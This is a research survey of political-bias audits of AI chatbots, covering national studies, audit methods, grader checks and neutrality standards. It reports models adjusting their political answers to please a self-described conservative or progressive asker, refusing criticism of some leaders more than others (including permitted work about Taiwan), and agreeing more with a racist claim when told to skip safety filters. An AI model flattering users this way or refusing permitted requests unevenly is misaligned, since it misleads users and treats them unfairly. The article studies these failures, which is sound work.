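| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

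All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, no model's distances to different parties differed significantly. Claude was exactly as far from the Left Party as from the Sweden Democrats. The researchers' university, Chalmers University of Technology, summarized the results in a press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). By contrast, Bruinsma and colleagues note that all the models leaned towards the Democrats in a similar test on American issues.

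The middle position may partly reflect how they measured it. A text that takes no side scores 0, so its distance from a party is 1 if the party mildly agrees or disagrees with the proposal, and 2 if the party does so strongly. A model that never took sides would therefore look closest to whichever party gave the most moderate answers. GPT came close to this, since on 77 of the 107 proposals most of its texts were neutral.

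The other models often argued for whatever the prompt proposed. No model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals in their neutral form, although some were left-wing and others right-wing. The wording may have encouraged this, since one "neutral" example asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. On average, the five models other than Grok favoured both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which would move the law in opposite directions. A model that agrees with left-wing and right-wing proposals alike gets an average score near the centre, even if none of its texts is balanced.

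Grok received the same prompts as the other models, so its differences from them are harder to dismiss. It scored −0.46 on a third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the Act. It was also the most supportive of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22, while the others averaged −0.03). Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects such results to Elon Musk, who has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own political views. Yet overall Grok was no closer to the Moderates than to the Social Democrats, so its rightward lean was concentrated in migration, crime and gender.

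Danish researchers found a somewhat clearer lean to the left. In February and March 2026, they tested models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families on statements from Danish voting-advice tests. All the models came out at or left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party, according to *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen news release.

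The pattern was different when the researchers asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters. The chatbots recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance too often, but also the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats, all on the right, as their first choice. These recommendations do not simply lean left. This may be because the models favour parties with a distinctive profile and overlook those that are similar to others, but the university's account contains no evidence on this.

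### English and Chinese

The same model can take different positions in different languages. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, had two American and two Chinese models write about 30 issues concerning the United States and 30 concerning China, in both English and Chinese. Subtracting the percentage of unfavourable texts from the percentage of favourable ones gives the following balance:

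| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen 3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On China-related issues, every model was more favourable when prompted in Chinese. On US-related issues, prompting in Chinese made the American models slightly more favourable and the Chinese models less favourable. The balance is only a rough guide to sympathy for a country, because the US issues include cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a text that favours such cooperation is not pro-American. On average, the language of the prompt affected the results slightly more than the model's country of origin did.

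Models that tend to agree with any statement could distort such comparisons, as they may have done in Sweden. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) guarded against this by giving each model both a statement and its reverse. If a model agrees that China is more to blame than the United States for some dispute, and also that the United States is more to blame than China, the two answers cancel out. Even so, all 11 models, including the American ones, gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English.

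*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) reports that 15 of 17 models answered questions about Taiwan's sovereignty differently in the two languages. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, takes a side on which answers are better, but the finding that the answers changed doesn't depend on that view.

Elbouanani and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with China and Russia scoring lower in their own languages than in English. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. A model writing an essay in Chinese has to supply arguments and may draw them from Chinese sources, while a model labeling a finished sentence has little to add. No one has tested this explanation by giving both tasks to the same models.

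### Criticism of governments

Models may also differ in which leaders they will criticise. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in March 2026: two each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and one each from Meta and xAI. Testers asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in five places that rarely or never punish such criticism (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) and five that do (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The testers wrote in English and sent the requests from Australia.

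The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that the models refused 14% of requests about the first group and 34% of those about the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. When it refused one request about Turkey's president, it wrote that it followed a rule against such material about any political figure, but its other answers contradicted this.

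Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests about the permissive group and 59% about the restrictive one, while Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter in both groups, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The restrictions do not fully explain the refusals, because within the permissive group Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, a democracy, and 7.5% of those about the other four places.

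These refusals do not show that the models sympathise with authoritarian governments. When asked for a yes-or-no opinion, the models more often recommended supporting the permissive governments. They also more often advised against protesting in the restrictive countries, but usually cited the danger to protesters. That concern makes sense for someone in Bangkok, but the requests came from Australia, where a flyer criticising the Thai king is legal.

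## How much of the measured lean comes from the test?

A model's score on a fixed set of questions depends partly on the answer format, the wording of the questions and who seems to be asking, though researchers often treat it as a property of the model, as they would with a person. When researchers vary these conditions, most models still lean left of centre by default, but the size of the lean changes a great deal.

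This problem appeared early. In 2023 newspapers reported a finding that ChatGPT sided with Democrats. Colin Fraser then showed that the result depended on whether researchers asked the model first about the average Democrat's views or the average Republican's. With the order reversed, ChatGPT agreed with Republicans most of the time, according to AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*

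### Forced choices

The Political Compass offers four answers to each of its 62 statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues reviewed 12 papers that had given the test to language models and found that ten used prompts meant to force a choice. They then gave the test to ten models of the time without forcing a choice. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and even the most compliant model failed to pick one for about a quarter of the statements.

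The researchers read 100 of the answers that the test could not score. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only six were refusals. Most of the 100 were reasonable replies to a political question, so forcing a model to give a scorable answer measures what it does when it can't give its usual one.

The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. Asking GPT-3.5 for its opinion of each statement, instead of how it perceived the statement, moved it from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one. (Both axes run from −10 to 10, and negative scores are left-wing or libertarian.) The test's own website placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump closer together than that in 2020. Still, all ten wordings put both GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model in the libertarian-left quadrant.

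Röttger and colleagues also asked these two models to take a clear stance in a longer text, such as a blog post. On about a third of the statements, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test mostly disagreed in its own writing. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. About two thirds of the changes on economic statements moved the models to the right, and most of those on social statements made them more libertarian.

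This does not prove that free writing reveals more right-wing views, because a general tendency to disagree could have the same effect. A left-leaning model will mostly agree with left-wing economic statements, so disagreeing with more statements of every kind would move its score to the right. On the social axis, the cause may be the test's mix of statements. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, judged that agreement is the right-wing or authoritarian answer to 25 of the social statements and the left-wing or libertarian answer to only ten.

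But such habits cannot explain the whole left lean. Of the test's 62 statements, Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 where agreeing is the right-leaning answer and 20 where it is the left-leaning one. They scored answers from −2 (strongly left) to +2 (strongly right), so a model that chose "agree" every time would average (36 − 20) / 62 = +0.26, and one that chose "strongly disagree" every time would average −0.52. Five of the six models they tested scored −1.10 or lower, which is further left than a model could score by giving the same answer to every statement.

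### Three hundred versions of the same test

Averaging over many versions of a test gives a better estimate of a model's lean. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues did this in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026) for eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They gave each model the Political Compass in 300 combinations of language, instructions, framing, answer labels and option order, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. Without such variation, a model that always picked the first option would land 4.36 points from the centre of the social axis, regardless of the statements' content.

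Language was one of the strongest influences on scores, often shifting them by 0.5 to 0.8 points across the 14 languages tested. That is too little to reverse the lean of the larger models, most of which stayed in the libertarian-left quarter. The second-largest Gemma model, for example, averaged −2.73 on the economic axis.

Some framings had stronger effects on particular statements. One was an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out their answers, the instruction raised their agreement with a claim of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step scale.

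Debevc and colleagues divided the variation in a model's score into two parts. If C is the score and s is the version of the test, then

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first term measures how undecided the model is within one version, and the second measures how far its average score moves between versions. A score that is steady within one version can mislead. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of agreeing with a statement under one wording and a 49% chance under another. An auditor who samples many answers will see a nearly even split both times, but one who takes only the model's most likely answer will see complete agreement turn into complete disagreement. Debevc and colleagues found that in the larger models, especially Qwen's, settings that removed randomness from the answers made the scores more sensitive to the prompt.

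With averaging, a model that answers at random scores zero on both axes and looks like a centrist. The smallest Gemma model landed near the centre, but only 50% of its economic answers pointed left, which is the share expected by chance. The share for the largest Gemma model was 71%. An auditor who ranked the two by distance from the centre would call the smaller one more neutral, even though it was barely responding to the content of the statements.

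Telling a model to be centrist may make its answers milder without making them balanced. This instruction cut the largest Gemma model's "strongly" answers to economic statements from 61% to 21%, but 64% of its answers still leaned left.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* defends the Political Compass by citing Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. This is a fair defence of using the test to find the direction of a model's lean, but it does not justify treating the exact coordinates as meaningful, or ranking two models when the gap between their scores is smaller than the shift a change of wording would produce.

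### When the asker names a party

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to the views it attributes to the user. To test whether it affects political audits, Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 responses in April 2026 from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models the Political Compass, a quiz from the Pew Research Center and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion polls. For the poll questions, they used the Wasserstein distance to measure whether each model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

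All six models leaned left on all three tests when they had no information about the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 poll questions that most divided the parties and put a sentence before each one: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another version said "progressive Democrat", with nothing else changed. For the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

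| Asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across models) | How often models said the asker wanted the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican, every model was closer to Republicans on most questions. Five of the six also crossed to the right of the Political Compass's midpoint, while GPT-4o stayed on the left but moved from −1.12 to −0.50. Introducing the asker as a university researcher auditing AI changed the share by no more than five points, so the models were not reacting to just any introduction.

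A model could read the sentence as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the effect. But they found a smaller shift in the same direction when the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and that introduction is harder to mistake for such a request.

Törnberg and Schimmel emphasise that the models moved much further right for a conservative than left for a progressive, with a shift eight times as large when measured by average distance from the asker's party. But models that already side with Democrats on three quarters of the questions have little room to move left. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive sentence raised the share of answers siding with Democrats from 73.5% to 89%, which is 58% of the way to the maximum. The conservative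 sentence lowered it to 28.5%, which is 61% of the way to zero. By this rough measure, the models accommodated both sides about equally. The distance measure has a similar limit, since single answers can't exactly match a party's spread of opinion.

Törnberg and Schimmel agree that the ceiling helps explain the asymmetry. They also use it to argue against the idea that training has made models resist conservative cues, noting that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). This is weak evidence because, with only six models, the correlation just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A model that starts further left must also move further to reach any given point on the right, so some correlation would appear even if the starting position had no effect on where the model ended up.

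### Does a guess about the asker cause the lean?

Törnberg and Schimmel also suggest that sycophancy accounts for part of the lean in ordinary audits, where nobody describes the asker. Without a description, models picked the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted 75% of the time, as the table shows. When prompted to describe the asker, they mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time, usually because of the multiple-choice format. The models may therefore be giving the answers they associate with a left-leaning academic.

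A simpler explanation for the 75% is that a model that treats an answer as correct may also say that the asker wants to hear it. The models also rated the asker as almost exactly centrist rather than left-wing, with an average of 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

Törnberg and Schimmel tested this more directly on the 30 most divisive questions by introducing the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing civics homework. The models' average distance from Democrats rose by only 0.03 for the retiree and 0.04 for the ordinary American, and fell by 0.01 for the student, compared with a rise of 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly to please a supposed academic, the retiree should have received much more conservative answers.

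Guesses about who is asking therefore seem to explain little of the default lean, although these three descriptions may have political associations of their own. Törnberg and Schimmel call the default lean real and do not claim that it would disappear under a neutral prompt. They object to treating the usual audit prompt as neutral and its result as fixed.

The shift for declared conservatives is the stronger finding, and it matters for predicting what users will read. A model that scores on the left in an audit can give right-of-centre answers to a user who mentions being a conservative. A chatbot that remembers past conversations might do the same even if the user doesn't mention it.

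### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing platform Gab. Its questions came from a study of how Americans perceive the slant of chatbots' answers, described in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). The newspaper recorded whether each answer presented only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both.

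ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, which Fox News's *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reported as left-leaning bias. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left's arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides' in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Grok 4.3 gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. Gemini offered arguments from both sides (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) raised the possibility of an effect on voters, but the test measured only what the chatbots wrote.

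The *Post* had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. Few users set such limits, and 30 words leave little room for two sides of an argument. A later replication removed the restrictions one after another for GPT-5.5, the model behind the main free version of ChatGPT, and for Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the share of answers that presented only left-leaning arguments.

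| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the *Post*'s instructions | similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, removing the instructions eliminated about 46 of the 64 points between the top and bottom rows. One instruction told the models not to give "the essay" a title. It seemed to matter more than the reading level, though the difference was within the margin of error. The word "essay" may have prompted the models to argue for one side.

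The last step changed the questions instead of the instructions, keeping only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One excluded question asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. The *Post* had counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, but most Republicans would say no, so a model that argues only against conquest is not taking the Democrats' side.

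This filter is sensible for a test of partisan balance, but a threshold other than 30% would keep different questions. The final figures also come from an easier test. They do not mean that the *Post* misread the answers it received, since the replication's automated grader agreed with the newspaper on 178 of 180 labels.

Counting arguments can also hide a lean. A model that presented both sides every time but always sided with the left would be rated balanced under the *Post*'s method. The replication therefore scored the answers to the remaining questions more strictly, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 as graders. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers, although only 21.1% failed to give the right's arguments real consideration. Judging each answer as a whole, they rated 67.4% at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% solidly on the left.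 Claude Opus 4.8 was more balanced, with 81.1% of its answers even-handed and 15.8% slightly left of centre.

GPT-5.5 therefore usually leaned left in this test but seldom ignored the other side. The 80% figure poorly describes the model's ordinary answers, though it may be a fair warning about products that require very short answers.

### Conversations that demand a decision

In most of these tests, models answer one question at a time, but users often continue a conversation and press for a decision. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work or a city's decision to protect undocumented migrants. Each scenario had four stages, in which the model reacted to a conflict, weighed competing loyalties, stated what was non-negotiable before a deadline, and explained what it had sacrificed. Versions of Grok, GPT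 and Claude graded the answers for political values and commitment to a position, although Claude was also one of the models tested.

Commitment averaged 3.08 for direct political questions and 4.47 in the role-plays, on a scale from 0 (no stance) to 5 (a strong stance and a commitment to act). It peaked at 4.75 in the third stage. The models' political position hardly changed, moving by an average of 0.61 points on a 200-point scale between the first and last stages. No model moved by more than 8.5 points.

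The models took firmer positions without drifting left or right, but the design can't show that conversation alone made them firmer. The third stage asked for non-negotiable positions, so a model could not answer without sounding committed. Khetan and Khetan did not include a comparison conversation of the same length with neutral follow-up questions, so their result is better evidence about the effect of pressure to decide than about the effect of more turns.

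They checked their graders with a deliberately balanced answer, which received an average score of +15.5 on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models averaged between +24.8 and +38.6, which is only about 9 to 23 points to the left of the balanced answer. The eighth model, Grok, averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero. If graders in other audits, such as the replication of the *Post*'s test, had a similar tendency, they would have overstated how far left the answers were.

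### What a sound audit must vary and report

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on the tasks people actually give them. For a chatbot, that means letting it answer at ordinary length, under the product's normal instructions, and allowing it to decline to take sides. An auditor who forces a choice should report how they forced it and how often the model declined to choose when it wasn't forced.

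The auditor should then vary the parts of the test that might change the result without changing the political question, such as the wording, the order of the options, the language and the asker's stated politics, using matched left-wing and right-wing descriptions. The auditor should also sample several answers to each version, because a single answer can't show how much the model's answers vary. Tests that use natural conversation may also need follow-up questions, some neutral and some that press for a decision.

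Audits should report the spread of results as well as the average. Törnberg and Schimmel found that GPT-5 was closer to Democrats on at least 70% of divisive poll questions when the asker was not described, and on about 15% when the asker was a conservative Republican. The summary "GPT-5 leans left" omits most of that finding. Röttger and colleagues recommend making local claims, which specify the conditions tested, instead of global ones. Local claims also make it easier to compare audits that seem to conflict, since readers can see whether they tested the same thing.

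Auditors should also publish the questions, explain how they chose them, and count how many make agreeing the left-wing answer and how many make it the right-wing one. Pairing each statement with its reverse would reduce the effect of a model's tendency to agree or disagree regardless of content. If models grade the answers, they should first grade texts that people have judged to be left-wing, right-wing and balanced, so that readers know what score a balanced text receives. Auditors should check the individual answers behind a score near the centre, because moderate answers, random answers and strong opinions that cancel out can all produce one.

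## What would a politically neutral model do, and can that be scored?

A grader can recognise a balanced answer only if someone has defined balance. Researchers and developers have used at least five standards, and the same answer often meets some but not others.

### One question and five standards

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, along with other questions, and had Americans judge the answers. A model from Alibaba favoured abolition because execution gives people no second chance, and did not mention deterrence or victims' families. Harrison reports that readers thought this answer leaned left. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides, and readers thought its answer was neutral. Hall (2025) adds in *AI's Political Architecture* that readers placed an answer from Amazon's Nova fairly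 far to the right.

Google's model did best if a neutral answer is one that both sides see as fair. But its answer takes no position, and most people do, so it fails if neutrality means matching public opinion. Suppose 55% of Americans want to keep the death penalty. A model that matched them would answer "keep" in 55 of 100 conversations and "abolish" in the other 45. Its answers would be representative overall, but each user would get a one-sided answer.

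Another standard is to treat mirror-image requests alike, which can be checked only by comparing the answers to both. Alibaba's model would meet this standard if it wrote equally good speeches for and against abolition on request, whatever it said when asked for its own view, while Google's would fail if it wrote only one of the speeches.

It is easier to check whether a model withholds opinions. Google's answer passes this test and Alibaba's fails, but a flat refusal would also pass. According to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026), chatbots mostly avoided recommending a party before the election, though Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference.

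Finally, a model could state the facts whichever side they help. American courts have exonerated people on death row, which helps the case for abolition. If research on deterrence is inconclusive, the model should report that, even though it weakens a common argument for keeping the death penalty. An answer would fail this standard if it presented both sides but repeated a claim about deterrence without indicating how strong the evidence is, even if readers in both parties called it fair.

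Developers usually combine several standards. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says Claude should offer no unsolicited political opinions, stay factually accurate, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request, in terms their supporters would recognise. The last two aims conflict when the best case for a viewpoint depends on a doubtful factual claim.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

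Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model could be fully neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political views reject. Taking a moderate position is not neutral, because moderate views are also political, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that a model was neutral either, since its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hard to know. Models also produce their answers partly at random, so one that was neutral on average could still give a biased answer to a particular user.

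They also question whether neutrality is always desirable. It respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, but many users prefer a model that shares their views, and covering every viewpoint could mean including poor information.

Their own reply to the impossibility argument comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. This seems right. The argument rules out an answer that is neutral by every standard, but not a comparison between two answers. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's, its developer can correct the difference without first deciding where the political centre is.

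*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as inconsistency. By this definition, people who say they hate cats are not biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. The definition needs no neutral midpoint, but somebody still has to decide which subjects are counterparts. The paper's 50 pairs include gun control and Second Amendment rights, which match well, but also systemic racism and rugged individualism. It is hard to see why a fair writer would treat a claim about society and a personal ideal the same way.

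Researchers can also measure neutrality against the model's own arguments instead of an outside midpoint. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write for a policy, against it and neutrally, then measured where the neutral texts fell between the other two. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did, although most of the total variation came from differences between prompts in the same language. The method can show that what a model writes as neutral changes between Thai and English, but not which version is fair.

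Fisher and colleagues suggest eight ways to approximate neutrality. One is to refuse to answer, which frustrates users and creates a new bias if the model refuses only one side. Another is to avoid the question by giving related information, but if a user asks what share of the budget schools should get, stating the current share may look like an endorsement of it. A model can also present all reasonable views, although somebody must decide which views are reasonable and the answer may be very long. Or it can take a side and label the answer as slanted.

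The other four concern whole systems. A developer can aim for the same answer whoever is asking, match each user with a model that shares the user's politics, or disclose the system's overall lean. Society can also rely on a variety of models with different leanings. The first two approaches conflict. The models that gave more right-leaning answers to self-described conservatives in Törnberg and Schimmel's test were closer to matching the user than to giving everyone the same answer. Hall told Harrison that offering a choice of political models would make people feel less coerced, but could also leave them hearing only what they already believe.

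### Asking Americans what looks slanted

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had the public judge the political slant of models' answers. They put 30 political questions to models from eight companies, then showed people answers from different models side by side, with the models' names removed. They asked which way each answer leaned, if at all, and averaged the judgements to give each model a score. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a total of 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans.

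On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in most companies' models. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second. In a later run on major models released by late summer 2025, Grok scored furthest left and only Gemini did not lean noticeably left.

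The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words like "balance" and "complex", and people found them less slanted and better. Perceived slant changed most among Republicans. Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they saw them as unslanted. This may not show that people prefer neutrality, since they could see an answer as unslanted because they already liked it.

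This method measures trust well, and most of the questions were about values rather than facts. But if one party's voters reject a well-established finding, a model that reports it will look slanted to them. The method also provides little evidence about what happens when a user asks for a speech supporting one side. The researchers told Fox Business that they were assessing how users perceive models, not what companies intend (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*).

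### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test for bias within each answer. OpenAI chose 100 topics and wrote five questions on each: one neutral, two mildly slanted and two emotionally charged, with one liberal and one conservative question in each pair. For example, among the questions about the US border with Mexico, the charged liberal one contains the phrase "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one contains the claim that the country "is being invaded".

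A version of GPT-5 then graded each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user did not ask for a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without good reason

The grader combined these into a score from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. These numbers mean little on their own, because even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score 0. Comparisons between questions are more informative. Bias was slight on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones.

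OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. This sounds like near-perfect neutrality, but most people use ChatGPT mainly for other things, and a recipe or a spreadsheet formula is very unlikely to be politically biased. If only political responses can show this bias, then

share of all responses that are biased = (share that are political) × (share of political responses that are biased)

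If 0.01% of all responses are biased, that is 1% of the political ones when 1% of responses are political, and 10% when only 0.1% are. OpenAI acknowledges that the low figure partly reflects how rare politically slanted questions are, but does not say how rare. Even a tiny share can be many responses, since 0.01% of a billion is 100,000.

### Anthropic's mirror-image requests

Anthropic's test compares a model's answers to opposing requests instead of grading each one separately. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, funny stories and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model had helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. It also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

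| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% | no |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% | yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% | no |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% | yes |

As the last column shows, Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. In Anthropic's later test of Claude Sonnet 5, described earlier, a prompt like this raised the score by 9.5 points, so it could explain the whole gap between Claude and GPT-5. Llama's 66% shows that it often helped one side more than the other, but these scores don't show which side a model helped more.

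Anthropic checked the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade some of the same answers. It agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 94% of the time, and with GPT-5 92% of the time. Human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

These percentages overstate how well the graders agree, because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The graders also disagreed most about the model with the lowest score. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which Llama 4 had answered one request only with vague remarks about how complex the issue was.

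Newer Claude models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. A Claude model again did the grading. With so few failures left, the test can no longer distinguish very well between new Claude models.

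### A good score on one test and a bad one on another

Grok has had some of the most conflicting results. In 2025, Americans judged its answers to be further left than those of any other major model, while Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test. Both results can be right, because a model may favour the left when a user asks what the country should do but write equally good essays for either side on request.

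Phan and colleagues, who work mainly at the Center for AI Safety, ran Anthropic's test on newer models in 2026. They also asked each model to argue that various people and ideas were good or bad, and had GPT-5.5 grade the answers for framing and helpfulness. The framing score measures whether the model described left-wing and right-wing subjects in similar terms, for example by not adding caveats for only one of them. The helpfulness score measures how fully the model did what the user asked.

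| Model | Anthropic's test | Framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Models that looked almost perfectly even-handed on Anthropic's test did far worse on framing. In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity that attributed harms to the religion and its institutions. When asked for the same critique of Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" on any religion and criticised particular laws and movements instead. Phan and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed the same with other graders. Graders differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias, so the exact framing percentages are less reliable than the ranking.

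A model can get a good framing score by hedging everything, or a good helpfulness score by writing propaganda for whichever side the user names. Phan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both scores.

Grok 4.3's low score on Anthropic's test does not reflect an extreme position on policy. When Phan and colleagues made models choose between pairs of US policies, they placed Grok 4.3 at +3.0 on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Claude Opus 4.7 was at −5.0 and GPT-5.5 at −8.0. Grok was therefore nearest the middle on policy and the least even-handed in its help. (The politicians' positions are themselves simulations by a Llama model, so the distances are rough.)

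Amayuelas and colleagues used Anthropic's grading method on 12,318 pairs of texts in 16 languages. Their grader, Gemini 3 Flash, rated 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. All 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, and uneven help favored the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side.

That is not necessarily a left-wing bias, because the supporting side also favoured national identity or defence operations. Some of the unevenness may be justified. Models hedged the opposing texts more, and an accurate article against environmental policies might need more qualifications than one in favour. A test that requires equal treatment will count the extra hedging as bias even when the evidence is unequal.

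### Who should do the grading?

Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges. If training has given a model a political bias, the model may not recognise that bias in an answer. Hall and his co-authors also found that models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. And even an accurate grade may not persuade people who distrust the company. (Hall discloses paid work for Meta, one of the competitors, on unrelated matters.)

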